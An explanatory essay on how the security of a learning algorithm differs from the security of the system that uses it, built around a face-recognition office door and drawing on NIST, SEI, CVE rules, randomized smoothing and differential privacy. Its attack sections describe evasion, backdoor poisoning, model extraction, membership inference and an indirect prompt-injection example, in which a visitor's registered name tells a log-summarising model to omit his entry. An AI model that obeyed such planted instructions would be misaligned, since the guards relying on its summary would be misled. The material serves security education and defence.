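# Security of a machine learning algorithm and security of its application

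## Learning algorithms, models and the systems built on them

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Such software recognises faces, filters email, detects malware and answers questions. Attackers disguise their faces, tamper with the examples, or query the software until they extract information its owner meant to keep secret. The security of a machine learning algorithm is its resistance to such attacks, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose. The security of an application is the security of a particular product or installation, which depends on locks, passwords and people as well as on what the software has learned.

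The usual vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the security of a machine learning algorithm with the security of its application. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably, and does the same with "AI system" and "AI applications". This does little harm in a catalogue of attacks, but it does more when somebody has to sign a statement that a product is secure, so the terms need separating first. The example used here is an office door that employees open by face recognition.

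### From photographs to a door

Suppose that an office with 200 employees buys a face-matching door. Long before the sale, the supplier collected training data consisting of several million photographs of many thousands of people, each labelled with the person's identity. Hardly any of these people work in the office. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns this data into a model. It starts with a neural network whose numerical parameters are arbitrary, runs photographs through it in batches, and changes the parameters slightly after each batch. These changes gradually make the network produce similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. After many rounds, the supplier stops training and keeps the resulting model.

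That result is the model. It consists of the learned parameters and an architecture, which fixes the calculations and their order. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose nearly the same definition after reviewing 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They had reason to propose one, because definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms outnumbered those of "AI model" by 83 to 43, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the source of much of the wording in law and standards, had changed its description of a model. In 2022 it described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, and in 2024 as a core component that makes inferences from inputs, which fits a face matcher better.

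By itself the model opens nothing. Given a picture x, it returns f(x), a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and other parts do the rest. A camera takes the picture. Preprocessing software finds the face, crops and straightens it and evens out the brightness. On their first day employees stand in front of the same camera, and the system stores the list of numbers for each of them as a template, t₁ to t₂₀₀. When somebody walks up to the door, the system computes the similarity s between the new list and every template, and it releases the lock if the best match is good enough:

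max s(f(x), tᵢ) ≥ τ

An installer sets the threshold τ, which is not learned in training. A higher τ lets in fewer strangers but also rejects more employees, such as those with new glasses. Five failed tries in a row trigger a ten-minute lockout of the reader. A guard at the front desk can open the door by hand or stop someone who has just walked through it. Logs record the time, score and picture of every attempt.

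The model and all these parts together make up the AI system. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines an AI system as any engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It is debatable whether a guard can be part of an "engineered system". Sun and colleagues point out that the OECD's 2019 framework allowed for human sensors and actuators, so a credit-scoring program would form one system with the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan. It makes sense to include the guard when considering security, because a burglar will take the guard into account.

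The templates also belong to the system, not the model, which would be unchanged if the office deleted all 200 of them. Companies have argued with regulators over this distinction. When regulators objected to Clearview AI, a US firm that had trained a face recognition system on up to three billion images, the firm answered that its algorithm and its database of face data were separate components and that the algorithm was neutral. Sun and colleagues report that Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though they attribute the difference mainly to privacy law.

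Deployment, the last of the four terms, can mean a particular installation of a system or a phase in its life. The office might fit the same product, with the same model and threshold, to its front entrance, where a guard sits, and to a server room at the back, where the reader works unattended all night. These are two deployments, and a trick that fails at the entrance may work at the server room. Deployment is also the phase in which the model does live work, and attackers can interfere both during it and before it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this stage from the training stage, and the OECD similarly distinguishes the input that developers use to build a system from the input from which a running system infers its outputs.

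### What "secure" means for a door

To call a door secure, we need some idea of what must not happen. A security policy states this. The office's policy might require that only employees and admitted visitors enter, that employees can get in within a minute during working hours, and that face templates and entry logs are available only to people who need them.

These clauses correspond to protecting integrity, availability and confidentiality, the three categories security specialists have long used to sort their problems. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same categories to attacks on machine learning. An integrity violation makes a system work against its objectives and produce what the attacker wants, such as an open lock. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. They call the third category "privacy" and include in it leaks of training data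 and of the model's parameters or architecture.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which a policy leaves out. A dismissed employee who wants to get back into the building knows about the lockout, has photographs of her former colleagues and can stand in front of the camera, but she cannot change the software. A dishonest engineer at the supplier knows the parameters and can alter the training data, but may never come near the building. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with full knowledge of the system white-box, those with little or no knowledge black-box, and those in between gray-box. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and they explain that analysts make it to test a system against the worst case. The same door can keep out the employee and fail completely against the engineer, so a claim of security has no definite meaning unless it specifies the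 attacker.

Accuracy is a different property from security. If the matcher admits one random stranger in ten thousand, that rate is an average over people who are not trying to get in. An attacker picks the employee he most resembles, studies her photographs, and can return with a better disguise if he fails. Inaccuracy can also break the policy without any attack, as when the matcher admits a courier who happens to look like the head of accounts. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures of this kind outside their taxonomy because no adversary is involved. The office still has to consider them, because anyone who finds out about a natural confusion can exploit it.

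Security also differs from robustness to accidents. Low winter sun, a dirty lens or a fashion for large scarves can make the matcher fail. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for people who build and run such systems, lists an attack, unfamiliar inputs and gradual drift in the data as possible causes of a sudden rise in errors, and warns that designers cannot rely on the model itself to detect the rise. The causes may look alike to the guard, but they need different remedies because an attacker can adapt to a defence. Usage of the word "robustness" also varies. Vassilev and colleagues use it for the ability to withstand attacks, while ISO/IEC list robustness, reliability, accuracy, safety and security as separate properties on which buyers can compare products.

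Safety in the wider sense is freedom from harm, whatever the cause, and it can conflict with security. For example, a door designed for safety unlocks if the power fails during a fire, so that people can get out, but a burglar who knows this may cut the power to get in.

### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the trained model gives a wrong output, often one that the attacker has chosen. The altered input, called an adversarial example, may differ so little from an ordinary one that people do not notice. At the door, the altered input reaches the model through the camera. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that caused face recognition systems to miss the wearer or match the wearer to somebody else. Criminals have mostly used simpler methods. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000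 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. The door's designers therefore have to consider simple disguises as well as the techniques that researchers develop.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker inserts or changes training examples or tampers with the parameters or the training code. The resulting model may be worse at everything, or it may fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which a particular pattern in the input triggers the error. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as the pattern in face recognition. A matcher with an earring backdoor would behave normally in every test in which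 nobody wore the earrings. The attack happens at the supplier, possibly years before the office buys its door. If the door keeps retraining on the pictures it takes, an attacker can also poison the model after installation. Attackers relied on models that kept learning after release in the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect, which include Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter. A personnel clerk who enrols a friend's face is not poisoning the model, because he corrupts only the list of templates.

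In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to work out its architecture or parameters. The result is usually a copy that behaves much like the original but is not identical. A face-recognition door that shows only a green or red light and locks after five failures reveals very little to such an attacker, while a network interface that returns similarity scores reveals more. Attackers usually use the copy to prepare a further attack. A dismissed employee, for example, could test disguises on it without triggering a lockout. Even without a copy, Vassilev and colleagues report, recent black-box methods can evade image classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. A computer can easily send that many over a network, but a person would struggle to make that many attempts at a door.

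Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than other examples, and this difference shows in their outputs. This attack, too, is possible wherever someone can query the matcher, especially if the answers include scores. The attacker learns whether a person's photograph was among the millions the supplier trained on, so the victim may never have been near the building. He does not learn who works in the office, since that information is in the templates and the logs. Membership hardly matters for a set of holiday pictures, but if the supplier had used photographs of patients with a rare disease, membership alone would disclose a diagnosis.

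Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text. An attacker who writes instructions into that material can get the model to follow them instead of those from its designer or user. The face matcher reads no text, so this attack doesn't work on the door system as described. It could work if the office added a language model to read visitors' emails and issue day passes, or to summarise the night's log for the guard. A visitor could then register under a "name" that contains an instruction to leave his entry out of the summary. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect, because the attacker never prompts the model directly and only controls something it will read. The office would have a new vulnerability even though the matcher was no weaker than before.

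Many burglars will use none of these methods. One might follow an employee through the door before it closes, and another might steal the administrator's password and lower τ until every face matches. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, which is sensible for a catalogue, but these attacks also break the office's policy. The National Cyber Security Centre starts with the whole system. It says that a model is often just one component among many and that complete security is never possible, so designers should work out what happens to the wider system when the model fails.

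A salesman who says that the door's machine learning is secure may mean one of three things. He may mean that the supplier's training procedure produces models that resist some class of attacks wherever they are installed. He may mean only that the model in this product is secure. Or he may mean that strangers do not get into this office, which also depends on a guard he doesn't know.

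## Where the algorithm ends and its application begins

Cryptographers had to separate the strength of a method from the strength of its use long before the same question arose in machine learning. A cipher is a procedure that scrambles data with a secret key, and mathematicians can look for weaknesses in it without knowing who will use it. When a bank uses the cipher, security also depends on the bank's clerks, contractors and cables. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described what had gone wrong in practice. Customers who were suing British banks over cash withdrawals they denied making had hired him as an expert, and he had interviewed former bank employees and criminals and read the victims' statements.

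### The cash machine and its cipher

Most cash machines of the time derived a customer's PIN from the account number. The machine encrypted the number with DES, which was then the standard cipher, using a secret "PIN key". It converted the result to decimal digits and took the first four. In Anderson's example these are 0224, and the bank adds an offset of 6565 to give the customer her chosen PIN, 6789. Anyone who learned the PIN key could forge a card for any account at the bank.

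The designers had prepared for attacks on the cryptography, but Anderson found that most frauds came from implementation errors and bad management. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that handed out cards and PINs through its branches might expect employees to steal some about twice every working day. At one bank, the device that guarded the keys would not work with the only terminals staff were allowed to buy, so a contractor lent them a laptop. Managers and auditors used the laptop to create a key that the bank would share with VISA. The laptop recorded this key, and the contractor later used it, he said only for fun, to obtain the bank's PIN key without having to break DES.

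European governments wanted to build up a stock of security products certified as free of known technical loopholes. Anderson objected that the scheme assumed almost faultless implementation and operation, which most of the organisations that would buy the products could not achieve.

In the United States, NIST examines a cryptographic algorithm separately from the device around it. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, which dates from 1995, tests whether a vendor's product computes an approved algorithm correctly. The vendor declares what its implementation supports, such as the lengths of message it accepts. A server then generates matching test inputs and checks the implementation's outputs, so NIST never receives the implementation. A vendor must pass this test before it can pass the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, which covers the whole device or software package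 that holds the keys and does the encrypting. NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, even if its algorithm has passed.

A customer can easily read too much into either certificate. The algorithm certificate shows that the implementation is correct, but not that the cipher is strong, which depends on how well it has withstood attempts to break it. A module certificate would not have kept the contractor's laptop out of the bank.

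Much of this carries over to machine learning. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) sorts vulnerabilities into four levels: the configuration of one installation, an implementation, a protocol and an algorithm. The weaknesses that researchers found in DES in the early 1990s affected every protocol that used it and every implementation of those protocols. A weakness in a learning procedure can similarly affect the models and products built with it. A door controlled by face recognition is also as likely to be badly managed as a cash machine.

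The comparison fails when it comes to defining a correct output. An encryption standard specifies the correct output for every input, so a server can check the answers digit by digit. Nobody can specify the correct output of a face matcher for every possible picture, which is why the supplier trained it on examples. A tester has to check a sample of inputs or prove a property for a limited class of changes to the input.

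In cryptography, the algorithm is usually more secure than its application. Spring and colleagues thought that vulnerability managers had probably last dealt with an algorithm-level flaw in 2008, when attacks on MD5, a procedure for computing digital fingerprints of files, became practical. They wrote in 2020 that nobody knew a secure way to use gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters by which the door's supplier trained its network. Anderson's banks had put a good cipher into a badly run organisation, but a buyer of machine learning may have to worry about both the algorithm and the organisation using it.

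### Two definitions and a test

The security of a learning algorithm is the degree to which the learning procedure and the model it produces resist a stated class of attacks, whatever system contains them. Write A for the procedure, D for the training data and f = A(D) for the model. The class of attacks says what somebody may do to D or to the inputs of f, and what he may see of the parameters and outputs. A finding then assigns a value to these things and to nothing else. For a model that names the person in a picture, one such value is robust accuracy:

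robust accuracy = the share of test pictures x for which f(x′) is right for every x′ in B(x)

Here B(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, such as all those in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

An application is secure to the degree that a particular system, in its setting, prevents or limits violations of its security policy by the attackers it faces, including those who attack the model. Unlike the formula, this definition includes the system, the setting and the policy.

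A property belongs to the algorithm if someone can state it and check it without naming the system that uses the algorithm. The matcher's robust accuracy on a published set of photographs is such a property, because two laboratories that know nothing about the office can measure it and compare results. "Strangers do not get into the office" is not, because it refers to the office itself. Some claims can be stated without naming the system but can't be checked that way. For example, anyone can state that attackers will never collect enough answers to copy the model, but checking it requires knowing how many answers the system gives out, and to whom.

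The distinction between an algorithm and its application can be subtle, as it is for the threshold τ. A graph of the error rate under attack at every possible τ describes the model, but choosing one value for the server room and accepting the errors that come with it is part of the application.

The same training procedure can produce a reliable matcher from clean photographs and a backdoored one from poisoned photographs. A security claim about the procedure therefore has to specify how much control the attacker has over the training data, while a claim about a trained model covers only that model's parameters.

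### The same hat at a door and in a pharmacy

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Spring and his co-authors worked, gives a hypothetical example in *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. The comments respond to a draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2019) released for discussion and has since replaced with the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. In the example, a model counts the people in a video frame. Its logging feature, which the owner can switch on or off, saves a small picture each time the model counts somebody.

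One customer installs the model at a door that people open with a badge and a PIN. Its policy is that nobody may enter without using both. A pharmacy chain installs the same model to count customers waiting in line, so that it can plan its staffing. Its policy is that only authorised people may see the count and that the customers must remain anonymous, so the logging has to stay off.

Suppose the model often overlooks people in winter hats. At the door, an intruder can put on a hat and follow somebody with a badge inside, which is a security violation. In the pharmacy, hats make the count wrong and spoil comparisons between shops in warm and cold regions, but nobody learns anything they should not. SEI calls this a robustness problem, even if an adversary designs the hat to fool this model, because the wearer's intentions do not turn an error into a security violation. The logging feature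 reverses the two cases, since the pictures it saves help auditors at the door but breach the policy in the pharmacy.

By the test above, the rate at which the model misses people wearing this hat is a property of the model, and it is the same in both places. But whether the hat breaks security depends on the application.

SEI's conclusion that the crafted hat is not a security matter at the pharmacy is debatable. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an integrity violation when an attacker makes a system work against its objectives, and someone who makes the queue look short so that the chain sends too few staff has arguably done that. SEI's conclusion follows from the policy it wrote for the shop, which covers the protection of information but not accuracy. If the chain added the reliability of the counts to that policy, the hat would become a security matter there too, although neither the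 hat nor the model had changed.

### Cases near the border

Some components are so closely tied to a model that people disagree about whether they belong to the algorithm or to its application. The test classifies properties rather than whole components, and most of these components have properties of both kinds.

Of the measures outside the model, input preprocessing is the closest to it. If the supplier ships the matcher with a fixed step g that shrinks and smooths every picture, a laboratory can test the combination f(g(x)) against attackers who alter x, and the result applies wherever the two are used together. The laboratory must tell its attackers about g, since a defence that works only against people who are unaware of it will not last. But if the office puts a lamp above its own camera, the lamp's effect has to be checked at that door. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) lists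 preprocessing, alongside spare sensors, among the measures that reduce risk without repairing the model, which is a fair description when a customer adds the preprocessing afterwards.

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. It changes the model's parameters, so its effects are properties of the model, and a tester can measure how often the model refuses a published list of requests. It also creates a new model. Lohn and Hoffman point out that copies of a base model tuned for different users may have different weaknesses. If a phone adapts its face recognition to its owner, a picture that fools it may not fool her neighbour's phone. Testers therefore need to recheck findings about the base model after every tuning.

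A system prompt is text that whoever deploys a language model places ahead of the conversation, such as "you are the reception assistant; never reveal who is in the building". It does not change the model's parameters. How reliably the model follows the system prompt when a visitor's message contradicts it is a property of the model, which a tester can estimate over many prompts and contradictions. Whether a particular prompt protects a particular office's secrets depends on the application, and may change whenever somebody edits the wording. One could quote the prompt in full and treat it and the model as a single object, which makes sense for a general-purpose prompt that a vendor supplies to everybody. But a prompt that lists the office's tools, staff and rules describes the system, even if it leaves out the name.

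An output filter checks what the model produces and blocks some of it. The filter is often a learned model itself, and researchers can measure its resistance to attack in isolation. The application determines whether every answer passes through the filter and what happens after the filter blocks one.

The boundary is clearer for a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the system copies passages into a language model's input. The application alone determines who can add or read documents. A visitor who plants a false document has not poisoned the model, just as the clerk who enrolled a friend's face did not poison the matcher. Only the model's tendency to follow instructions in copied passages belongs to the algorithm.

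A query limit fairly clearly belongs to the application, but it is useless unless somebody compares it with the number of queries an attack on the algorithm needs. With the office door's lockout, the thousand queries that a black-box attack may need would take about 33 hours, if such an attack worked through a camera at all. The model has the same weakness at both doors, but the guard at the front entrance would notice the attempts, while an attacker at the server room could spread them over a week of nights.

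### Can an algorithm have a vulnerability number?

The boundary between an algorithm and its application also matters when defenders record flaws. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that everyone dealing with it can be sure they mean the same one. US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, which accepts only entries with a CVE number. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms received CVE numbers.

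CVE-2004-2761, which records that attackers can make two different files with the same MD5 hash, was a precedent for giving a CVE number to a flaw in an algorithm. SEI's vulnerability team had also published a note, VU#425163, warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers at will, but the note had no CVE number. Under the rules of the time, if there was no secure way to use a specification, all products that relied on it shared one number. Computer arithmetic with decimal fractions did not qualify, because programmers know safe ways to handle its rounding errors, so each program that mishandled them got its own number. Nobody knew a safe way to use gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that by the letter of the rules it deserved a number.

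Several of them, and several of the analysts they worked with, were uneasy about this. Gradient descent has no owner who could issue a fix, and a model trained with it may sit where no attacker can reach its inputs. Many organisations commit to repairing every numbered vulnerability promptly, but the only remedy available here was to surround the model with other defences. Severity was also a problem. The usual scale is based on a reasonable worst case, and since somebody may use the algorithm to steer a car, the flaw scored the maximum of 10.0. Some analysts preferred to list it as a type of weakness, in the separate catalogue that describes kinds of mistake instead of particular instances. The paper makes no recommendation. We would expect these difficulties from the test, since exposure, severity and remedy depend on a product and its surroundings, and an analyst cannot determine them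 from the algorithm alone.

Finished models were easier to deal with. Researchers had printed a T-shirt whose pattern hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors. In a case like this, one can at least say which published models are affected and give specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, for which a deceptive pattern is much harder to make. CVE-2019-8760 may already be an identifier for a flaw in a finished model. It concerns Apple's Face ID, and Apple said it fixed the flaw by improving the machine learning models. But Face ID is a phone lock, which has an obvious policy about who may open it.

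A vulnerability's identifying number is most useful when there is a fix to install. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resistant to subtle noise. The winning entry lowered accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. They expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, who would have to decide how much risk to accept in their own systems.

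The programme has since rewritten its rules, and authorities that assign numbers may no longer decide a case solely because it involves machine learning. The current version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. It defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to do harm, or a condition that allows the violation of a security policy. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. A face-recognition door fits this definition better than gradient descent does. If one treats a crafted hat as a physical attack, the rules lead to the same verdict as SEI's, because physical attacks count only where a security feature, claim or policy is supposed to defend the product against them. Evading a detector that is known to be imperfect does not normally count either, which excludes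 most tricks against output filters. A product altered to contain a backdoor may qualify, so there is a stronger case for giving a number to the matcher with the earring backdoor than to the general weakness of its training method.

How far this extends to models themselves is still disputed. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) argues that hostile prompts, poisoned data and leaks look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the definition. NVIDIA releases its own models and would be among the companies whose models were assigned CVE numbers, though the argument does not depend on that. The following month Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, still called it unclear whether the programme was ready to record such flaws adequately. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group had begun to draft an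 official position, and later minutes record a need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) suggest that participants at a July 2026 conference again found gaps in how the programme assigns numbers but reached no clear consensus on broader changes.

### The attacker inside every claim

A sceptic may reply that the test does not separate the algorithm from its application, because every security claim about an algorithm already assumes an attacker. SEI itself holds that no model or system is secure in general, only in relation to a policy. Robust accuracy assumes an attacker who alters images within a limit, and a claim about membership inference assumes one who sees the model's outputs. On this view, no security property is intrinsic to an algorithm.

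That is right about the attacker, which is why the definition given earlier includes a stated class of attacks. But a class of attacks can be stated without describing the system that uses the algorithm. For example, a cryptographer can estimate how many steps it takes to recover a cipher's key, given the encryptions of messages of the attacker's choice. The cryptographer assumes a powerful attacker but nothing about where the cipher is used, so a hospital and an army that both check the estimate should get the same answer.

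Every such claim even includes a small policy, because a tester must know which output would have been right to count one as wrong. "Count every person in the frame" is one such policy, and the hat breaks it both at the door and in the pharmacy. The policy covers only the output, however. The possible consequences of a wrong output, such as an intruder in the building, depend on the rest of the system.

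The sceptic has a stronger case about how researchers choose the class of attacks. Spring and colleagues note that "threat model" has two meanings. Machine learning researchers, like cryptographers, define what their attacker can do, while defenders of working systems investigate what attackers have done or could do. The attacker that researchers most often define makes only tiny changes to the input. This restriction keeps the mathematics manageable and has taught researchers a good deal about how models behave. In practice, someone who can write to a file can usually change it as much as they like and has no reason to keep the changes small.

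So a figure can be correct and reproducible but of little use to a particular customer. The dismissed employee at the office door can wear printed glasses or a wig, which change large parts of the picture at once, but she cannot adjust single pixels between the camera and the matcher. If the laboratory's attackers could change each pixel's brightness by only 2 steps, the laboratory's result gives the office no assurance against her. Somebody who knows how the door is used has to notice this mismatch.

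## What can be shown about the algorithm itself

An office that wants to know how well its face matcher resists attack can ask the supplier for a proof, for test results, or for a chance to inspect the model. A proof covers every attack in a stated class, including ones nobody has invented yet, while a test covers only the attacks the testers tried. Inspection means examining the model's parameters or answers for signs of tampering. The supplier can offer any of these without knowing where the matcher will be used, but each depends on assumptions about the attacker and the data, which the office has to compare with its own circumstances.

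### Adversarial risk

Proofs and tests of resistance to evasion concern the same quantity. Take again a model f that names the person in a picture x, and the set B(x) of altered versions that the attacker may use. If y is the right name, the adversarial risk of f is the probability that at least one of these versions produces a wrong name:

adversarial risk = P(f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x))

The probability refers to random pictures of the kind the model will be given in use. Robust accuracy on a set of test pictures estimates one minus this risk. Suppose a model names the person correctly in 920 of 1,000 pictures, but for 300 of those, some permitted alteration makes its answer wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 92 per cent, its robust accuracy is 62 per cent, and its estimated adversarial risk is 38 per cent.

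Assessors cannot measure robust accuracy by trying every alteration. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, and if each may change by up to 2 steps in either direction, the number of altered versions has more than 100,000 digits. Assessors therefore set a lower bound by proving, for as many pictures as they can, that no permitted alteration changes the algorithm's correct answer, and an upper bound by finding pictures for which one does. If they prove 490 of the 1,000 pictures safe and successfully attack 250 others, the robust accuracy is between 49 and 75 per cent.

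### Proving that small changes cannot matter

Randomized smoothing is a way to obtain such proofs for large image classifiers. Instead of asking the base model f about a picture once, the operator makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, and asks f about all of them. The most frequent answer becomes the answer of the smoothed model. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration smaller than R can change the smoothed answer, where

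R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability that f gives its most frequent answer under the noise, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and R is the certified radius. If p₁ is 0.99, p₂ can be at most 0.01, and these convert to 2.326 and −2.326. With noise of 0.5, R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

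The proof assumes the worst base model f that fits the observed probabilities. The cloud of noisy copies around an altered picture overlaps with the cloud around the original, so f's answers on the two clouds cannot differ completely. In this example, after an alteration of size d, even the worst f gives the original answer with a probability of Φ(2.326 − d/0.5). This probability is 91 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and falls to 50 per cent at 1.16, where another answer could win the vote. The proof holds however f works and however it was trained. Cohen and his co-authors also showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because for any larger alteration there is some base model with the same probabilities whose smoothed answer changes.

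The operator has to estimate p₁ from a sample. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, the operator needs 688 copies to be 99.9 per cent confident that p₁ is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. On 500 of these photographs, their smoothed model was right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent, while its ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. A model with more noise reached a radius of 3 for 12 per cent of the photographs, but its ordinary accuracy was only 44 per cent. Researchers have since raised these figures, but operators still have to choose between a larger radius and a more accurate model.

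The guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model. It limits only the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The certified radius of 1.16 corresponds to changing a hundred brightness values by about 30 steps out of 255 each, or ten thousand values by about 3. Changing all 150,528 values by 2 steps, which few people would notice, gives a distance of about 3.04, which is outside the radius. If a pair of printed glasses changes 2,000 values by 100 steps each, the distance is about 17.5, fifteen times the radius.

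Each certificate applies to one picture, so the share of certified pictures in a test set is informative only if the pictures at the door resemble the test set. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, which doesn't help when the answer is wrong. If the matcher mistakes a courier for the head of accounts, smoothing may make that mistake more consistent. A smoothed model also abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker can make it abstain with alterations slightly smaller than the certified radius. At a door, this could keep an employee outside.

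### Proving that one record hardly matters

One of the earlier guarantees for smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues mention, borrowed its mathematics from differential privacy, a theory about what a computation reveals about the records that went into it. In machine learning, the computation is the training procedure A, which must include some randomness. It is differentially private if replacing or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. For every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set E of possible models,

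P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

A small ε means strong protection. The term δ allows for rare outcomes in which the limit fails, and when δ = 0 the limit always holds.

This limits membership inference. An attacker starts with some belief that a record was in the training data, perhaps because he knows the person and the hospital that supplied the pictures. Studying the model can multiply his odds by at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the limit for any initial belief, which is 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) if the attacker starts at even odds. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, his odds rise from 1 to at most 2.72, which is a belief of 73 per cent. At ε = 8, they may rise to 2,981, or 99.97 per cent.

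| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest belief after an even guess | Highest belief after a guess of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are ceilings, and an actual attack may fall far below them. But a model owner who advertises ε = 8 has proved very little about membership, and would need tests to show that the model leaks less than the proof allows. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) proposes that owners first decide how much belief they can tolerate and derive ε from that. To keep an attacker's belief below 60 per cent when it starts at 50 per cent, the owner needs an ε of about 0.4. When δ is greater than zero, *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) derives that the same ceiling on the attacker's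 accuracy applies except with probability δ.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is to change how the training procedure adjusts the parameters. For each example in a batch, the trainer computes the adjustment that example alone would produce and scales it down if it exceeds a fixed limit. The trainer then sums the adjustments and adds random noise, so that no single example has a clearly detectable effect. Large batches help because the same noise does less damage when it is spread over more examples.

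In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, trained in this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring the tiny δ, this means that someone who starts out 50 per cent sure that an example was in the training data can become at most 88 per cent sure. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a batch of roughly 518,000 examples. To test for memorised text, the team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The team detected no copying, even allowing for small differences, while every earlier Gemma model without this protection had copied some text.

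VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence corresponds to neither a document nor a person. If somebody's medical history fills ten sequences, each sequence is protected separately, but the history as a whole has no comparable protection. Some documents also entered the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. If the same passage appears in seven sequences, the limits multiply, and the attacker's odds could in principle grow by a factor of e¹⁴, or more than a million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact to which many sequences refer. They add that protecting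 each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

*The Local Model*, part of the documentation of the open-source privacy project OpenDP, explains the difference using taxi records. A guarantee for each person hides whether someone took any taxi, whereas a guarantee for each trip hides the single trip but may reveal roughly how many trips that person took. The supplier of the face matcher has the same choice. If its guarantee is for each photograph and it holds forty photographs of one patient, that patient has much less protection than the advertised ε suggests.

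Privacy of this kind reduces accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent, while Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size scored 39.8 per cent. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) likewise reports lower factual accuracy for VaultGemma, with 43 per cent against 52 on topics in artificial intelligence. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of privacy, because VaultGemma used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. Sinha and McKenna rate VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

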